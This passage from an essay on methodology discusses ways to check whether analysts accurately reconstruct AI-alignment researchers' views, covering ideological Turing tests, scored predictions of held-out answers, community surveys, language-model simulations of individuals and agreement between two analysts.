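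The test should use questions that different plausible reasons would lead someone to answer differently, and the judges should be able to ask follow-up questions. They should also mark separately whether an answer sounds right and whether it gives the right reasons. Even then, passing shows only that the analyst can state a view that members of the camp recognise. For example, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky could both accept an answer as typical of MIRI even if neither would have given it himself.

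### How the sceptics and the concerned summarised each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended with something close to an ideological Turing test. The organisers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, then sorted the answers under headings.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The full report by Rosenberg and colleagues confirms the omission. The argument appears in neither the sceptics' headings nor the quotations under them.

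But the argument rests on a single quotation, from a participant with the alias Yael: "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it requires several things all to happen. Every other heading on the concerned group's list draws on at least two participants. The organisers also wrote the headings, so the argument's place at the top may not mean that the group considered it the most important. The sceptics matched the other five of the concerned group's six headings. The concerned group matched only four of the sceptics' six, with no heading for the doubt that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, though one participant touched on it, or for the argument that 2100 is too soon.

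By this count the sceptics did slightly better, despite the omission the reader noticed. But counting headings gives every argument the same weight, and the missing argument affects how someone sets up the whole calculation.

The organisers themselves judged how well the lists matched, knowing which side had written each one. They didn't ask participants whether the other group understood their arguments, though some participants said unprompted that it didn't. With little extra work, the organisers could have run a blind test by removing the names from both groups' accounts of the case for concern, mixing the accounts together and asking the concerned participants to pick out the sceptics'. Some of the sceptics might have gone undetected. One, with the alias Blake, apparently wrote as if concerned, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

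### Predicting answers the analyst hasn't seen

Someone who understands a researcher's reasons should be able to predict what she will say about a new question. The analyst writes down a probability for each possible answer before seeing the researcher's actual answers, and then scores the predictions.

Suppose Vera, the invented researcher who worries about racing between AI companies, has answered four yes-or-no questions that the analyst hasn't seen. Twenty of her colleagues have answered them too. The error for each question is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a yes and the actual answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The baseline prediction uses no information about Vera, only the percentage of her colleagues who said yes.

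| Question | Colleagues who said yes | Analyst's prediction | Vera | Baseline error | Analyst's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should governments license the largest training runs? | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Do today's models deliberately deceive their testers? | 60% | 20% | No | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Will today's safety tests be enough for far more capable models? | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
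| Would you resign from a company that cut back on testing? | 50% | 80% | No | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Mean | | | | 0.185 | 0.175 |

A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The analyst favored the correct answer on three of the four questions but beat the baseline by only about 5%, because the fourth prediction was confident and wrong. The analyst's mean score would have fallen to 0.105 if that prediction had been 60% instead of 80%.

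If Vera had said yes to the last question, the analyst's mean would have been 0.025, so four questions are far too few for a verdict. But the mistake exposes the analyst's assumption that someone who blames accidents on reduced testing would refuse to work for a company that reduced it. Perhaps Vera thinks she could do more good by staying, and the reconstruction contains nothing about that.

The baseline addresses Forer's problem, because a summary that fits every alignment researcher doesn't help an analyst predict Vera's answers better than the group average does. The best questions are therefore ones on which her colleagues disagree. Predicting that she thinks alignment is important would score barely better than the baseline, since alignment researchers generally think so.

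The test can work even if the subject won't cooperate. A colleague can set aside a third of her essays before the analyst reads them, and write questions that those essays answer. The held-out essays should come from the same period as the rest, or the analyst may lose points because she changed her mind. Asking for a reason with each prediction also helps, since an analyst could be right that Vera supports licences but wrong about why.

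### Predicting a community

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* tested how well alignment researchers know their own field's views. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), of the company AE Studio, asked roughly 125 researchers how much they agreed with various statements, and then how much they thought the alignment community agreed.

The researchers predicted the community's views on research directions very well. They knew it was most enthusiastic about testing models for dangerous abilities and working out what happens inside them, and least enthusiastic about theory. They were wrong about several other things. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought the community did. They also thought the community saw alignment work as incompatible with making AI more capable, though most respondents disagreed. And they overestimated by a factor of about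 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic.

Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect who took the survey. Berg and colleagues found nearly all their respondents through posts on the forum LessWrong, and most were under 30. A respondent who said the community expected AGI within five years could have been right about the wider community, even if the survey's respondents expected something else. Still, an analyst who fills gaps in someone's views with what "people in alignment" think is relying on an impression that even insiders may have wrong.

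Predicting a group should be easier than predicting a person, because mistakes about individuals cancel out. If an analyst wrongly expects ten people to say yes and another ten to say no, the total is still right. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers would say yes to some question. An analyst who predicts 60% is exactly right about the group. But giving each researcher a 60% chance of saying yes produces a mean squared error of

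0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

which is hardly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

The same difference matters for claims about AI. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how different groups' answers are distributed. On questions held out from the kinds of survey it was trained on, about 4.5% of a group's answers would have had to change, on average, to match its prediction. Using the national figure for every group gives about 5.6%, which is only about one percentage point worse. Neither number measures how well the system could predict any one person's answers.

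### Models built to answer as a particular person

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each without picking the best. People then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% that the researchers had predicted. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

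GPT-3 is a very old model by now, so a current one would presumably do better. But the experiment is an ideological Turing test for one man, and it has the same weakness. The experts were choosing the answer that seemed most like Dennett's, so a model trained on his books could get its answers chosen by using his favourite metaphors.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested predictions instead. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, mostly about their lives and opinions. They also filled in surveys, and answered many of the same questions again two weeks later. A language model then received information about each person and predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The researchers withheld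 the person's answers to those questions. In the 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the results were:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
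| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview and the survey, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that most-common-answer baseline and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. We can't reasonably expect an analyst to predict a subject's answers more accurately than the subject repeats them, so it is worth asking the subject some questions twice to measure their consistency.

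An earlier version of this work became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, explains that this figure was the model's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers, not the percentage of correct answers. Dividing in this way raises every method's score. On the 2026 figures, always giving the most common answer would score 75%.

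Park and colleagues also looked for stereotyping. Given only a person's demographics, the model matched that person's answers 61% of the time and those of a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. Given the interview and survey, it matched the person 73% of the time and the simulation 64% of the time. An analyst can similarly check whether their predictions for Vera are closer to her answers or to those of a typical member of her camp.

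The simulated people were also too consistent. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in the simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in those based on the interview and survey. Language models seem to make ordinary Americans' views more coherent than they are, as Skinner accused historians of doing with classic writers.

A bullet-point summary of the interview did almost as well as the full transcript, with 68.7% correct against 69.4%. This is encouraging for anyone who works from summaries, but the test used multiple-choice questions about religion or government, which may not depend much on the hedges that summaries tend to lose. Better information didn't help the model predict behaviour. When participants played games for real money, no version of the prompted model predicted their choices more closely than using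 the average choice as the prediction for everyone. A model that can predict what a researcher will say about her employer's safety plan might therefore be no use for predicting whether she will resign over it.

A model's training data may also include alignment researchers' blogs. If the model correctly predicts Paul Christiano's answer to a question he answered in 2022, it may have memorized the answer. The test therefore has to use new questions, or ones the subject answered only after the model's training ended.

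### Two analysts and the same texts

Replication doesn't require the subject's participation. Two analysts work separately from the same essays, interviews and instructions. Each lists the subject's premises, marks each premise as stated or inferred, and names up to three cruxes. A third person, who doesn't know who wrote which list, then decides which items match.

When two analysts each write their own list of a researcher's premises, their agreement can be measured as the number of premises on both lists divided by the number of different premises across the two. This is simpler than kappa, which suits coders who choose from a fixed set of labels. If one analyst lists twelve premises and the other ten, and seven match, there are 12 + 10 − 7 = 15 different premises, and the overlap is 7/15, or 47%.

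That figure is more useful when split by type:

| | Different premises | On both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the subject | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Inferred by an analyst | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| All | 15 | 7 | 47% |

These two analysts mostly agree about which premises the subject stated, but not about which ones she left unstated. A reader could rely on the stated premises and should treat most of the inferred ones as one person's guess.

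The third person needs a rule for matching premises of different sizes. One analyst may write "companies will race and cut back on testing" as a single premise, while the other splits it into two. With strict one-to-one matching, two similar readings could look very different. It is probably best to let one premise match several, and to report how often this happened.

Two analysts will probably agree less often on a researcher's cruxes than on her premises, because researchers seldom say in their essays what would change their minds. If one analyst names the speed of government action as the crux and the other names whether models deceive their testers, they have a good question to ask her. If she won't answer, the published reconstruction should include both cruxes.

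Like coders, two analysts can agree because they share a misreading. Choosing them from different camps makes this less likely. When their lists differ, each analyst can use theirs to predict the same withheld answers. If one analyst clearly does better over thirty or forty questions, that is a reason to prefer their list. If neither predicts better than the group average, both lists may describe the camp better than the subject.
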